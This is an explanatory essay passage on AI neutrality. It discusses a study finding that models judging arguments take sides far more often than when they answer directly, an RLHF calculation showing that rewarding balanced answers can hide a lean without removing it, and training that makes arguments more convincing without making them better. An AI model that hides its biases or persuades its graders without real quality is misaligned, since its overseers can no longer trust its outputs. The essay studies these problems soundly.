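A model that gives balanced answers may still take sides in other roles. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas and political disputes to whether live music is more enjoyable than recordings. They tested five models, the newest from 2024, in three roles: answering the questions, judging two short arguments for opposite answers, and judging a debate between two copies of the same model. The models could always choose a neutral answer or declare a tie.

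On controversial questions, the models were far less neutral as judges than when they answered directly. Their share of neutral verdicts was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when they compared two arguments, and 35 to 75 points lower after debates.

The exact solution to the RLHF objective suggests one reason why this might happen. Suppose a model starts with a 45% chance of arguing for closing the high street, a 25% chance of arguing against it and a 30% chance of giving a balanced answer. Graders reward the balanced answer by 0.5 more than either of the others, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a balanced answer by exp(5), or about 148:

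| Answer | Before | After | If the model must take a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| For closure | 45% | 1.0% | 64% |
| Against closure | 25% | 0.6% | 36% |
| Balanced | 30% | 98.4% | – |

The model now almost always gives a balanced answer, but when it does take a side, it is still 1.8 times as likely to argue for closure as against it. The reward for balance has hidden the lean without changing it. Real training also affects a model's behavior on tasks it was never graded on, so the lean could shrink or grow. But a developer who sees only balanced answers can't assume the lean is gone.

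However, a judge can prefer one argument without endorsing its conclusion. The prompts asked judges to consider qualities such as accuracy and depth, and one side may have argued better. Radharapu and colleagues point out that the share of ties after a debate depended almost entirely on which model was judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared ties in 8% to 11% of debates and the smaller Llama model in 62% to 65%, whichever models were debating. This suggests that some models declare ties more readily than others. The researchers take it as a sign that judges keep their original stance, but it is weaker evidence for that, because the share of ties doesn't show which side won the other debates.

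The finding still matters for training because a developer might use such a model to compare answers about the high street. Its choices would then determine the reward, and the model being trained could pick up a lean that never appears in the judging model's own answers.

Neutrality also requires someone to decide which questions are open. Where Radharapu and colleagues had people's votes, they generally kept questions on which no answer had more than 70% support. Under that rule, a widespread factual mistake would count as a reasonable view, and a moral question would count as closed once three-quarters of people agreed. They concede that people may disagree about whether a question is open, and give the example of whether Adam and Eve were historical figures. They also accept that a neutral answer is sometimes the wrong one. For instance, a developer may want a model to follow local law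 on alcohol, even though countries' laws differ.

Neutrality is a contested standard, but some versions are easier to defend than others. People on both sides of the high street dispute could probably agree that a model should describe each side in terms that side would accept, but they would find it much harder to agree on which disputes deserve that treatment.

### Whether a model could be a moral expert

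Training a model to withhold its moral opinions might be a waste if some of them are worth hearing. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a model could in principle be a moral expert, because it has learned from more moral argument than anyone could read in a lifetime, has no business interests to protect, and can consider each group's position.

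Such a model would be hard to recognise. People can identify good forecasters by their results, but moral questions have no comparable results to check. Agreement with human moral experts would help only if people could first identify those experts, and Kilov and colleagues' raters did not rate philosophers above anyone else. Agreement between several models would be better evidence if they had learned independently, but they share much of their training text.

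Training a model only on texts from before 1800 and seeing whether it condemned slavery would not reliably show that it had moral insight. Abolitionists were already publishing by then, so the model might just be repeating them. And condemning slavery would count as moral insight only to someone who already believed that slavery was wrong.

Realists can reply that this asks too much, because people often recognise good moral advice without known correct answers to check it against. A friend might point out somebody whose interests they had forgotten, or show that their principle has consequences they can't accept, and a model can do the same. The listener then relies mainly on an argument they can assess, and only partly on the model's word. But the experiments on misled evaluators showed that training can make an argument more convincing without making it any better.

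Some people doubt that anyone should take moral views on trust, even from a real expert. A councillor who votes against the closure only because a model called it unjust can't explain the decision to residents or tell whether it would still be right if the buses improved. Others think morality is no different from other subjects in this respect, and that people who know their own judgement is poor should defer to better judgement.

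If no moral claims are true independently of people's attitudes, an opinion about justice can't be accurate in the way that a sales figure can. But it can still be unreliable if it rests on factual errors, contradicts the model's other opinions or doesn't follow from what the user cares about. If a council's main concern is access for disabled people, a plan that removes all the disabled parking is bad advice even if there are no such moral truths. On this view, a reliable adviser correctly works out what the council's own priorities imply.

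The two positions therefore have similar practical consequences for now. Under either, a user can check a model's facts, consistency and arguments, but has no independent way to check its verdict.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, argues that knowing an expert human wrote a text is evidence that its view is worth considering. This would hold even if a model had produced exactly the same words. Readers don't have time to verify every detail, so they need evidence about how good the evidence is. Schwitzgebel thinks that experts' choice of words reflects things they have learned to be sensitive to, sometimes without knowing it. An expert who merely approves a model's draft adds less, because it is easy to agree with a sentence that one would never have written.

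In the comments, Dale Miller argued that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence that human authorship adds little. Another commenter replied that the author's judgement still counts because the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the reviewers. Matthew Braham asked whether an AI's solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would not be worth reading.

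That example shows a limit of Schwitzgebel's argument. It hardly matters who wrote a proof once somebody has checked it, but authorship matters more for arguments about justice, which readers can only partly check. Schwitzgebel's argument also assumes that human experts think better than current models. It would no longer be persuasive if models came to judge arguments as well as experts do, and the index described earlier suggests that the gap is closing.

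### Sorting the sentences of one answer

Suppose the council gives a model its traffic survey and the results of a public consultation, and asks whether to close the high street to cars. The model's answer has eight sentences:

| Sentence | What a grader could check | Reason to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Your survey counted 9,400 vehicles a day in May. | The figure in the survey | Strong |
| Most studies of similar closures found cleaner air on the street. | The studies, given several hours | Moderate |
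| There is a 70% chance that shop sales will fall in the first year. | Nothing until the year is over | Depends on the model's record with similar forecasts |
| The most serious objection is that some disabled customers could no longer park near the pharmacy. | The parking, but not whether the objection is the most serious | Strong for the parking, weak for the ranking |
| Most residents would accept a trial. | The result of a representative survey | Weak without a survey |
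| Reasonable people disagree about the closure. | Whether people do disagree | Strong, but it says little |
| Cleaner air matters more than a modest loss of trade. | Only whether the grader shares this view | None |
| The council should close the street at weekends for six months. | Only whether the grader likes the plan | None beyond the facts behind it |

Grading most improves claims like the vehicle count, because a grader with the survey can see whether the count is right. The council can confirm it in a minute anyway. The sentence about studies is riskier because a grader in a hurry would probably approve it without opening any of the studies, so the council should ask for the references and read at least a few.

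The objection about parking is useful even if the ranking is wrong, because the council may have overlooked disabled residents and can ask them how serious the problem would be. The consultation alone can't support the claim about residents, since people with strong views are more likely to respond.

The sentence about reasonable people is true in this case. But a model trained heavily to be neutral might write it about almost any political question, including some where the evidence clearly favours one side. The council can therefore learn almost nothing from it about how open this question is.

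The sentence about cleaner air could come from the pretraining text, a majority of raters, a written principle or saved information about the user. The council can test whether the opinion is stable by rewording the question or by saying that the council leans the other way. If the opinion changes without a new argument, the council should ignore the sentence. Even if the opinion stays the same, that is no evidence that it is right.

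The recommendation sounds sensible partly because it is moderate. As the voting example showed, training on comparisons can favour a compromise that few people would put first, so moderation isn't a sign that the model has weighed the issues well. A trial would still be useful, because it would give the council sales and pollution figures.

The council can get more out of the model by asking it to leave out its own weighting. Suppose the model estimates a 70% chance that the shops will lose £400,000 in the first year and a 30% chance that they will gain £100,000. The expected loss is then:

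0.7 × £400,000 − 0.3 × £100,000 = £250,000

If the only cost of the closure is the £250,000 in lost trade that the model estimates, the closure is worthwhile when the council values a year of cleaner air and quieter pavements at more than that. The estimate can be wrong, and the sales figures will help to show by how much. It is up to the councillors to decide what the cleaner air is worth and to defend that value to the shopkeepers.
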